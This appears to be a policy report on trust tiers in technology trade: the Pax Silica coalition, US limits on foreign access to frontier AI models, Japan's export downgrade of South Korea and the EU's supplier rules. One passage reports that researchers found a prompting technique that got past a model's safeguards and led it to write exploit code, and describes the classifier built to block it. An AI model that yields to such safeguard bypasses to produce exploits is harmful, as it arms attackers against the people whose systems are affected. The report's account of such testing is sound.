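Nine foreign governments signed in San Francisco. Chip exports to three of their countries (Qatar, Singapore and the Emirates) need a licence. Five of the nine, including India and Israel, were in the middle tier of the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, which would have capped their chip imports less than two years before the Trump administration chose them as close partners.

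A country with gas fields and a sovereign wealth fund can be a good investor in a refinery even if American officials doubt its customs checks. India's position is harder to explain this way. In January 2025 BIS thought large clusters of chips in India needed limits, but since May 2025 exporters have needed no licence to send the chips to ordinary Indian buyers. India's controls did not change that much in four months, but the American government had changed, and so had its view of what the limits were for.

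### The choice between American and Chinese initiatives

In July 2026 Xi Jinping launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a Chinese-led rival to the American initiative. A month later Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling partner governments that they could not belong to both. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the letter's central line: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft also calls a signature on the Declaration "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". Governments that refused to choose would lose access to investment opportunities reserved for members.

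The draft is addressed to all 35 signers of the AI Opportunity Statement, but at least ten of them had never signed the Declaration, which the draft describes as a commitment. The Declaration also does not mention membership in other organisations, so the State Department was adding a condition after governments had joined.

An American official defended the demand by saying it was hard to see how a country could be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while signing up to a competing Chinese vision. This argument has some force if members start to share confidential information, such as which of their factories depend on a single supplier, but less while the coalition mainly publishes declarations. A small country might join the Chinese organisation only to be present when others discuss technical standards.

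Stanciuc identifies Kazakhstan as the only country in both coalitions. It borders China and has minerals that both sides want, so it has good reasons to avoid choosing between them. The United States also offers Kazakhstan less than it offers Japan. The 2023 chip rule required a licence for exports to Kazakhstan because the country was in Group D:1, and joining Pax Silica did not remove that kind of requirement. If the State Department insists that Kazakhstan choose, it could lose a mineral supplier.

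### Dutch equipment and the MATCH Act

Congress may put much more pressure on the Netherlands than Helberg's coalition does. According to AIAIAI.FYI on 8 December 2026, the House's annual defence bill includes the MATCH Act, which is not yet law. The act is meant to make allies match American restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China. If they don't, the United States could apply its own export rules to their equipment.

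ASML has never delivered an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to China. The remaining dispute is mostly about its older deep ultraviolet machines, which Chinese factories can use to make fairly advanced chips by printing the same layer in several passes. A ban on servicing would affect machines already in China, which need regular maintenance and spare parts. The United States has leverage because ASML's machines contain American technology, including light sources developed in San Diego.

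Supporters of matching controls argue that a restriction on American toolmakers achieves little if a Chinese factory can buy what it needs from the Netherlands or Japan. American toolmakers also dislike losing orders to foreign competitors that face looser rules. The Dutch object that ASML would lose sales in one of its largest markets, and might face Chinese retaliation, because of a decision made in Washington. Revenue from those sales also helps pay for research on ASML's next machines, which American chipmakers will want to buy.

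The Pax Silica Declaration would not protect the Netherlands from the bill. The Declaration leaves each member with its own export policy, but a US law that covered ASML's machines would largely take decisions about exporting them away from the Dutch government. If Congress passes the Act in that form, other members will also have reason to question how much control their "respective policies" give them over their own exports.

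### Criticisms and Helberg's replies

Bean reports that critics call the coalition non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States, and object that it leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico. Bean still considers it better placed than similar groups.

Helberg has treated Pax Silica's loose structure as an advantage. In June he stressed its flexibility and practical projects, and at the launch he compared it to the G7. The comparison is reasonable in that the G7 has no founding treaty and works through repeated meetings. But G7 governments can act on what they agree because they control large budgets and central institutions of the world economy. Pax Silica's own fund had no confirmed appropriation eight months after it was announced.

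On Pax Silica's lack of focus, Helberg told the Financial Times that the technology to design chips, the machines to make them and the ports that ship them may all be in different countries. The San Francisco signers have agreed to share responsibility for the security of all three. Helberg's argument fits how the industry works and is a good reason to include ports and power stations. It also makes Mexico's absence harder to justify, because companies assemble many servers for the American market there.

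China objects to Pax Silica. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), from a Chinese state newspaper, accuses the signers of building "an exclusive small circle" and of politicising and blockading the AI supply chain. The Chinese foreign ministry says AI belongs to all humanity and countries should not divide it along ideological lines. When the coalition began, the State Department answered this kind of charge by saying the coalition was "not about isolating others" (The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies*). That answer is much less convincing given the draft letter of August 2026, which would penalise governments for joining a Chinese organisation. China also weakens its own complaint by restricting exports of gallium and germanium.

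Some EU governments think the rules the United States proposes are too broad and could limit their freedom to regulate technology, according to 凤凰网's summary of Financial Times reporting. *Pax Silica*, a paper from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, argues that the lack of a common European chip policy weakens Europe's bargaining position, and that a fragmented Europe is easier for the United States to manage. The Commission's signature in June partly addresses this, because the EU can now negotiate inside the coalition as one party. But if the Netherlands and Germany also sign separately, the United States can still deal with them one at a time.

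The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* points out that Pax Silica is not the first attempt at such a coalition. The United States already had a Minerals Security Partnership with many of the same governments, but Chinese refineries kept their lead. The 2025 Declaration condemns dumping and state-backed overcapacity, but it doesn't commit any member to paying more than the Chinese price for a new refinery's output.

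## Access to frontier models for foreign users

Foreign customers can use frontier models online without importing chips. In June 2026 the US government restricted this access for the first time. It made no exception for allies, not even those whose companies can import AI chips without a licence.

### How model access differs from chip access

| Form of access | What the user gets | How it can end | US export law in December 2026 |
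|---|---|---|---|
| Online service | Answers from a model on the developer's servers | The developer closes the account or switches off the model | No standing licence requirement; the government's power to impose one is in dispute |
| Transfer of model weights | A complete copy of the model | Nobody can recall a copy | No control written for weights; general bans still apply |
| Early access | Use of a model before its public release, usually online | The developer removes the user from its list | No export rule; a voluntary framework |

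A Japanese company that has installed H100s can keep using them even if the United States later refuses to sell it more, while a company that relies on an online model can lose access to it within minutes.

The main benefit of early access is time. Anthropic's Mythos model is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and a power company that gets it early can repair its systems before attackers have similar tools. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

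### What export law covers

BIS's old advisory opinions on cloud computing, still on its website in June 2026, treat online access to software as a service that export controls don't cover, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bill in Congress at the time, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS had none. The November 2026 rule doesn't settle the matter, because it controls the supply of chips to data centres, not the answers a model gives.

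Export law can apply even when nothing leaves the country. If a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a model online is hard to fit into this rule, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release.

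A copy of a model's weights is easier to classify. It probably counts as technology, so sending it abroad would be an export. BIS rescinded the 2025 control on weights in November 2026, so only the general rules remain. Under those rules, an American developer still can't send weights to Iran or to a blacklisted company without permission. Open-weight models are mostly outside the regulations because their developers have published the weights.

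BIS can also send a single company a private letter requiring it to get a licence, without changing the published rules. The Commerce Department used this power against Anthropic.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. It offered Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. By early May, the White House had already opposed a plan to widen access to an earlier version of Mythos (Claims Journal, 2026).

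Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic gave foreigners access without a licence, according to the Bloomberg report in NewsTimes, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

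Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody, Americans included.

Lutnick had sent what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Lutnick cited two provisions:

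- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act** allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the EAR** allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

News reports disagree about whether Lutnick explained the order. Bloomberg wrote that he gave no basis for it, while a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), says officials feared that Chinese or Russian military intelligence could use the models. Lutnick seems to have named the type of risk the regulation requires but given no evidence for it, which also fits Anthropic's complaint that the letter lacked specific details.

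### How allies fared

The usual rule for deemed exports depends on nationality. Showing controlled technology to a Japanese engineer in California counts as an export to Japan, which often needs no licence because of Japan's favourable place in the Country Groups. The June order instead put Japanese, Canadian and Chinese citizens under the same requirement.

Allies also lost a tool they had been using for defence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the sudden shutdown weakened their cyber capabilities and left them unsure what would happen next. In the same month, the EU and several European governments signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) concludes that, for the most advanced AI, allies will have to get used to being trusted only in some cases.

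On 26 June, Commerce relaxed the order for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5. Anthropic could now provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex to Lutnick's second letter, and to their foreign employees. Lutnick could change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. These organisations' foreign employees could therefore use the model, but an allied government's cyber agency could not.

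### The restoration and what Commerce kept

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, 19 days after switching it off. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier works against the Amazon technique over 99 percent of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

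Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports more concrete terms, under which Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. The second condition gives Commerce a lot of freedom, since Commerce decides whether circumstances have changed.

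Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give foreign partners Mythos 5, but it still offered the model only to US organisations and said it was coordinating with the government to add international ones. A German electricity company without access in July 2026 therefore couldn't get it by challenging an export rule or applying for a licence.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that Commerce didn't have to put the order through an interagency review, and it had not done so (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy Departments review ordinary licence applications, but "is informed" letters don't need their formal approval. The State Department, which manages relations with allies, therefore did not have to approve an order that covered all of those allies' citizens.

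### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government acted earlier with OpenAI's next model, before its launch. The National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science policy office asked the company to release it first to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

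OpenAI agreed and started the preview on 26 June. The preview had 20 partners, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quartz (2026), and chief executive Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, so the restriction lasted at least 12 days.

This was a request, not an export order, so OpenAI could in theory have refused, but two weeks after the shutdown of Fable it had little choice. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from those who need them, including "global partners". OpenAI did not name the 20 partners. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, understood them to be US companies.

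### Project Glasswing

Anthropic runs its own early-access scheme, Project Glasswing. It began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, who used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to search their software for flaws and found more than 10,000 serious ones within about two months. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, each of which has to meet its security requirements. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

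Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* names 14 of these countries, citing a Financial Times report based on an unnamed source. Eight are in Europe (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland), and the other six are Canada, India, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. All 14 are in Country Group A:5, the standing US list of closest partners, and all except Switzerland and India were in the top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule.

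Anthropic's announcement mentions neither list. A company looking for large infrastructure operators in friendly countries might well choose these names on its own. Anthropic also discussed the expansion with the US government, which could have influenced the choice. Either way, the private scheme's geography closely matches that of the export rules.

Few organisations in these countries benefit directly. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if the number were only 200,000, the roughly 200 Glasswing partners would make up

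**200 ÷ 200,000 = 0.1 percent**

The rest depend on partners to repair the software they share. This can help a great deal with a common operating system, but not with software that a local hospital wrote for itself.

### Daybreak

OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak, accepts applications from a wider range of users and has two levels. Daybreak Blue is open to individuals and organisations, and makes several general models less likely to refuse defensive security work. Daybreak Red is for approved organisations that test systems by attacking them with permission, and it includes specialised models. In an OpenAI evaluation of complex hacking tasks, the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent of requests and the general model completed 1.5 percent, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*.

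When deciding who gets access, OpenAI says it considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use, and whether the applicant can strengthen security more widely. It does not list nationality, though it could consider nationality when assessing risk. Foreign governments do not get access automatically. In April 2026, OpenAI briefed the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, on an earlier cyber model. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers.

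Foreign organisations can also benefit indirectly, because OpenAI lets 16 large security companies, including IBM, Cisco and Sophos, build its models into their services. OpenAI has also committed $1 billion to subsidised access for poorer organisations, such as water systems and local banks. That programme begins in the United States and is to expand abroad later, according to Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI launches Daybreak for frontline defenders*.

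### The White House trusted-partner programme

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary framework for the most capable models. A developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which developers and officials choose together. The stated aims are secure innovation and better protection of critical infrastructure.

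Under the order, a trusted partner is an organisation, such as a bank or a software company. The order doesn't provide for approving a country, such as Japan or France. The term has a different meaning in the Pax Silica Declaration, and signing the declaration doesn't put a country's companies on the list.

Little is known about how officials choose members of the White House's AI whitelist. The administration completed its framework for testing AI models in early August and showed it only to the companies involved. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), developers have to keep a model in a high-security environment during the government's review, limit their own employees' access and log who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part in the review. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the framework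 in September. That month The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as highly sought after in corporate America, with rules that nobody outside the administration knew.

It is also unclear how much the government controls the companies' own schemes. In July, sources told CNBC that the administration had begun dictating who could use new models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the partner lists of Glasswing and Daybreak now need government approval. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases by private companies, and the administration calls participation voluntary. Altman's memo about GPT-5.6 fits the sources' account better than the denial, at least for that model.

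Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether foreign governments qualify. The clause on choosing partners has no nationality requirement, and Anthropic has said more than once that it is working with the government to add international partners. Foreign organisations are therefore probably eligible in principle, but US organisations have received access first each time.

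### The dispute over UK testing

The United Kingdom set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and leading developers have voluntarily let it test models before release. Anthropic says the institute helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the June launch.

In September 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had released its Mythos 5.1 model only to US organisations, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to it.

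A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners got the models. The official said the US went first "because they're American companies", and called this the policy for every new frontier model. Britain's role in testing Fable doesn't disprove that, since US officials were testing the same model and may have started earlier.

The request affects the order of testing and doesn't forbid British tests. But if the developer releases the model soon after the American review, the institute has less time to find problems that the Americans missed. The United Kingdom is in the Five Eyes, was in the top tier of the Diffusion Rule and signed Pax Silica at its launch. If its testers are still left out of the first round, no other ally can expect to be included.

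### Reasons, objections and replies

The government's concern about Mythos is easy to defend. Anthropic says the model finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mayer Brown, which doubts the legal basis of the June order, accepts that public evidence supports a risk from foreign military intelligence. Online accounts are also easy to share, so a customer in an allied country who looks honest may not be the real user. The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, who leads Pax Silica, defended the curbs as a way to keep infrastructure safe.

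Cutting off all foreigners from Fable is harder to defend. Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models, and several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit. If this is right, the cutoff took away a product that allied companies were paying for without denying Chinese military intelligence anything it couldn't get at home. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion. But Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the office that does such assessments. Anthropic says researchers from that office agreed that both its old and its new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

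Lawyers object that the order doesn't match its legal basis. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in named countries, but Lutnick used it to require a licence for Canadians. Commerce would also have to show that an answer from a model releases the technology behind it. Harvard Law Review expects the department to rely on distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce much of the original model's ability, giving someone access to it starts to resemble giving them the technology.

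The essay finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule excludes ordinary finished programs, even though programmers can sometimes work backwards from them to the source code. Another theory, which the essay credits to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that a particular answer could itself be controlled technology if somebody needs it to develop a controlled item. That seems sound for detailed instructions for making a controlled weapon part, for example, but it doesn't justify requiring a licence for every conversation.

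Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the order a week later, so a court may never decide the point.

Critics of different political leanings say the government has created a licensing system without admitting it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, notes that the executive order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, yet Commerce restricted Anthropic's models ten days later. It warns that a secret list could favour a political party or a company in which the president's family has invested. It accepts that a president may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, but calls for disclosure and court review when that happens. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe models, under a transparent process set out in law.

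Kessler replied to lawmakers that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security. A private letter is faster than a public rule, which matters if a dangerous model is already online, but the need for speed doesn't explain why the August framework is secret. Kessler also said that developers who skip the voluntary route now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" for restricting who gets their models. That makes the route less voluntary for developers and for the foreign customers they might otherwise have served.

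### Countries have no legal rank for models

No published US export rule currently classifies countries by how much access their people may have to frontier models. The Diffusion Rule would have done this for model weights, but BIS never enforced it. The June order distinguished only between Americans and foreigners, and it is no longer in force. General embargoes still block access from a few countries, and developers choose to exclude some others.

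US agencies usually test the most capable models first, and selected US organisations get access next. Large organisations in friendly countries follow, most of which the export lists also favour, and then the general public gets a version with stronger safeguards. Officials and companies can change this order for each model without amending a regulation. A Swiss bank can check the Country Groups to confirm that its location doesn't create a licence requirement for H100s, but there is no similar list for access to the next Mythos model.

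## How Japan, the EU, India and China classify suppliers and customers

Other governments sort countries and companies by trust, and they don't always agree with the United States. In 2019 Japan downgraded South Korea, another US ally with a large chip industry. The European Union and India mostly classify suppliers of network equipment. China keeps many foreign products out of state purchasing and restricts trade with foreign companies it considers hostile.

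### Japan's Group A

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) licenses exports of sensitive goods, and the cabinet decides which countries get easier treatment. These countries form Group A, which officials called the "white countries" until 2019. METI's *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2025) lists 27 members: 21 in Europe, plus the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Argentina and South Korea. India, Israel, Singapore and Taiwan are not in the group, although all four get favourable treatment under the standing US lists.

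Countries in Japan's Group A take part in the multilateral export control regimes and strictly enforce their controls, according to Mondaq's *Major changes to catch all export controls effective October 2025*. Regime membership is public, but the Japanese government judges for itself how strictly a country enforces its controls. Turkey belongs to all four regimes but isn't in Group A.

In *On the Update of the Application of Export Controls* (2019), CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises exporters on trade controls, explains the two main benefits of membership.

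- **Exemption from catch-all controls.** These cover goods that are on no control list. For other destinations, an exporter needs a licence if it knows the goods may help somebody develop weapons, or if METI tells it to apply.
- **The general bulk licence.** One licence covers many shipments of listed goods for up to three years, and an exporter with fairly simple internal checks can get it.

The exemption for Group A is weaker than it used to be. Under METI's *Cabinet Decision on the Cabinet Order to Partially Amend the Foreign Exchange* (2025), the ministry can notify an exporter that it needs a licence even for unlisted goods going to Group A. The main aim is to stop buyers from routing goods through these countries to somewhere else, which is also why BIS listed Singapore and Malaysia. METI can require a licence for one suspicious sale without downgrading the whole country.

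### The downgrade of South Korea

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2019 | METI announces stricter controls on exports to South Korea |
| 4 July 2019 | Three chipmaking materials need an individual licence |
| 28 August 2019 | South Korea's removal from the favoured list takes effect |
| Later in 2019 | South Korea removes Japan from its own favoured list |
| July 2020 | The World Trade Organization (WTO) sets up a panel at South Korea's request |
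| March 2023 | Japan allows bulk licences for the three materials again; South Korea drops its WTO complaint |
| 24 April 2023 | South Korea restores Japan to its list |
| 21 July 2023 | South Korea's return to Group A takes effect |

The three materials were photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (which etches and cleans wafers) and fluorinated polyimide (a heat-resistant plastic). Haggard and Kim, who studied Korean survey data on the dispute, say Japan tightened export procedures and suggested it could go further. It did not ban exports of the materials. An exporter had to submit its contract and a certificate in which the buyer promised not to use the goods for military purposes. The standard period for a decision was 90 days, though CISTEC said reviews were normally quicker and that a licence covered a whole contract, not one shipment.

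These licences did more harm than the loss of Group A status. A country outside the group can still receive goods under other kinds of bulk licence if the exporter has strict internal controls, as most large Japanese companies do, but METI ruled out all bulk licences for the three materials.

The announcement, METI's *大韓民国向け輸出管理の運用の見直しについて* (2019), gave as its reasons that trust between the countries had been badly damaged and that "inappropriate cases", which it did not describe, had occurred in exports to South Korea. Many Koreans saw the controls as retaliation for their Supreme Court's 2018 rulings ordering Japanese companies to compensate victims of wartime forced labour. METI replied in an August 2019 statement that it was only ending a preference that no other Asian country enjoyed.

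The way the dispute ended supports the Korean reading, because the political settlement came first. At a summit between the two countries' leaders in March 2023, Japan promised to lift the restrictions (The Korea Times, 2023). A month later METI held two days of talks in which it examined how well South Korea's controls worked (METI's *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023)), and the cabinet approved the return to Group A in June. Better Korean controls may still have made the decision easier.

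South Korea had little chance to appeal. METI invited public comments on the removal, as it does for other such changes, and the only outside forum was the WTO. South Korea argued there that Japan had caused needless delays, uncertainty and costs, according to Kim's *Korea-Japan Engage in Full-Scale Legal Battle Over Export Controls at WTO*. It took more than a year to get a panel, and South Korea dropped the case before the panel ruled. In its own, faster response, South Korea put Japan alone in a category just below its top group, as Asia Economy's *Government to Reinstate Japan's White List from the 24th* describes.

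### What the controls did to trade and production

*The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) has the best measurements. It compares Japanese exports of the three materials to South Korea with exports of the same materials to other countries and with exports of related products. This removes changes that affected all Japanese chemicals or all Korean purchases, such as those caused by the pandemic.

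| Material | Japan's share of South Korean imports, 2018 | Effect on Japanese exports to South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 32% | Down 96.8% in the third quarter of 2019 |
| Photoresist | 88% | No clear effect |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 21% | No clear effect |

Because the model uses logarithms, the estimate for hydrogen fluoride was −3.440, which converts to

**e^(−3.440) − 1 ≈ −0.968, or −96.8 percent**

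Monthly Korean imports from Japan were still down 87.1 percent after a year, from $5.29 million in June 2019 to $680,000 in June 2020 (Asia Economy's *[One Year After Japan's Export Restrictions] No Major Damage Reported*).

The trade figures show no effect on photoresist partly because they cover the whole customs category. Japan restricted only the kind for EUV lithography, which makes up less than 1 percent of that category by weight. It costs about $3,500 to $4,400 a kilogram, while the average for all Japanese photoresist entering South Korea in 2018 was $150. A shortage of it could have stopped the most advanced production lines while barely changing the trade figures. METI also relaxed the rule in December 2019 by allowing three-year licences for some photoresist sales.

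South Korean buyers found other suppliers. Imports of hydrogen fluoride from the United States and Taiwan rose. Makioka and Zhang estimate that the value of photoresist imports from Belgium was more than ten times what it would have been without Japan's restrictions, though Belgium had sold so little before that this was only about a tenth of Japan's 2018 sales. The price per kilogram also jumped, which suggests that Belgium had begun to supply the restricted EUV kind. Samsung reportedly bought it from a joint venture between the Japanese company JSR and a Belgian research centre, which was outside the reach of Japanese licensing.

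The South Korean government also paid for production at home. In August 2019 it named 100 strategic products and planned to spend 7.8 trillion won on them over seven years. Samsung began to use Korean-made hydrogen fluoride in part of its manufacturing. Makioka and Zhang looked at the accounts of the main producers:

- Sales of four Korean chemical companies were 38.7 percent higher in 2019–2021 than in 2016–2018, and their investment roughly tripled from 2019 to 2020.
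- Sales of four Japanese companies' South Korean subsidiaries rose 55.7 percent between the same periods.
- Sales of the Japanese parent companies fell by 2.6, 2.3 and 10.3 percent in three successive years, or 14.6 percent in total.

Makioka and Zhang say these figures are only suggestive, because eight companies are too few for a proper statistical test and Korean sales were already rising before 2019. Still, the figures fit the trade data and suggest that Japan lost part of an export business to factories in South Korea, some of them Japanese-owned.

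The wider effects are less certain. South Korean imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands fell by an estimated 98.6 percent in the third quarter of 2019, perhaps because companies put off installing machines they might not have the chemicals to run. But a few expensive machines can change a quarter's total, and the memory market was weak that year. South Korean exports of such equipment to China rose more than eightfold, which may mean that Samsung and SK hynix moved some production to their Chinese plants. If so, Japan's controls on South Korea, a fellow US ally, helped China's chip industry.

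Hydrogen fluoride was fairly easy to replace because Japan supplied only a third of South Korea's imports and several other countries made it. A buyer would have far fewer options if the same pressure were applied to EUV machines or the best AI chips.

### The EU's toolbox for 5G networks

The EU's current approach to risky suppliers dates from January 2020, when member states and the Commission agreed on non-binding recommendations for 5G mobile networks, known as the toolbox. Under the toolbox, each government should assess how risky its suppliers are, including whether a foreign state could interfere with them, and keep high-risk ones out of the most sensitive parts of the network. The toolbox does not name Huawei or China.

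By June 2023, 24 of the 27 EU countries had passed or were preparing laws that let them restrict suppliers, but only ten had restricted any. Sweden banned Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer, from its 5G networks in 2020. Germany waited until 2024 to agree with its operators that they would remove the two companies' parts from core networks by the end of 2026. An operator with networks in several countries could therefore use Huawei equipment in one country but not in another.

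In January 2026, the Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act, which would make the earlier guidelines binding on all member states (Kara, 2026, *EU's Evolving Governance of High-Risk Telecom Technology*). In *The spotlight on suppliers*, Charalambous and Michael (2026) call the Act the natural next step after the toolbox.

### The proposed Cybersecurity Act

As the Commission wrote it, the proposal would let the EU classify whole countries:

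1. **Risk assessment.** The Commission or at least three member states ask for a joint assessment of a supply chain, which national experts have to finish within six months (Access Partnership's *Protecting the ICT supply chain*).
2. **Country.** The Commission decides whether a country outside the EU poses a serious and structural risk.
3. **Key assets.** The Commission identifies the equipment and software that matter most in each sector.
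4. **Restrictions.** The Commission can ban high-risk suppliers' components from these assets, after considering the cost and whether other suppliers exist.
5. **Suppliers.** The Commission publishes a list of the companies affected.

The risk in the second step is "non-technical", meaning that a foreign state might use a supplier to disrupt services, tamper with products or steal data. Hogan Lovells' *EU Cybersecurity Act 2.0 proposal* lists the main criteria as the country's laws on access to data and components, its cybersecurity policies, and its record of cyberattacks.

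Under the European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), a company counts as high-risk if it is based in a designated country or controlled by that country, one of its companies or one of its citizens. This goes further than the American headquarters test, because a firm in Dublin could count as high-risk if a single owner from a designated country controlled it. The Commission would not have to find anything wrong with the product. If a supplier refuses to explain its ownership, the Commission may presume that it is high-risk.

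Suppliers would have better rights than South Korea had in 2019. The Commission would have to hear a company's response before listing it, and the company could ask for a new assessment if its ownership changed. It could also pay a fee to apply for an exemption if it had clear evidence of safeguards against foreign interference. The Commission would have to decide within nine months and could require regular outside audits. Exemptions would be public, so rivals could see who had one.

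Companies that use banned equipment would face fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or €700 million for a telecoms group with sales of €10 billion. Mobile operators would have at most 36 months after the supplier list is published to remove the equipment. *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports a warning from the chief executives of 17 European operators that this could use up the money they need for 5G and 6G networks and interrupt services. The newspaper has an interest in publicising the warning, but Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) notes that operators would have to pay for integration and testing as well as the new equipment.

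China objected at the WTO in June that the EU's proposed criteria are arbitrary and discriminatory (Global Times, *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting*, 2026). A Chinese trade promotion body asked the EU to judge products by their performance and drop rules aimed at particular countries (Xinhua, *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs*, 2026).

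By the end of November 2026, member states had reportedly dropped the power to designate countries because they feared Chinese economic retaliation. They want to keep the power to ban individual companies' equipment, according to *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026). Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, called the decision a problem and suggested that the EU would lose influence if it did not name its adversaries. The Parliament and the governments still have to agree on a text before the proposal can become law.

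The retreat leaves a gap in the draft, because most of its supplier listings require a country to be designated first. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission could act without that step against a single foreign company, and every business it controls, if the company poses a significant risk to at least three member states. Governments could build on this, but they would have to justify each ban separately, and Huawei could contest grounds other than its nationality in court.

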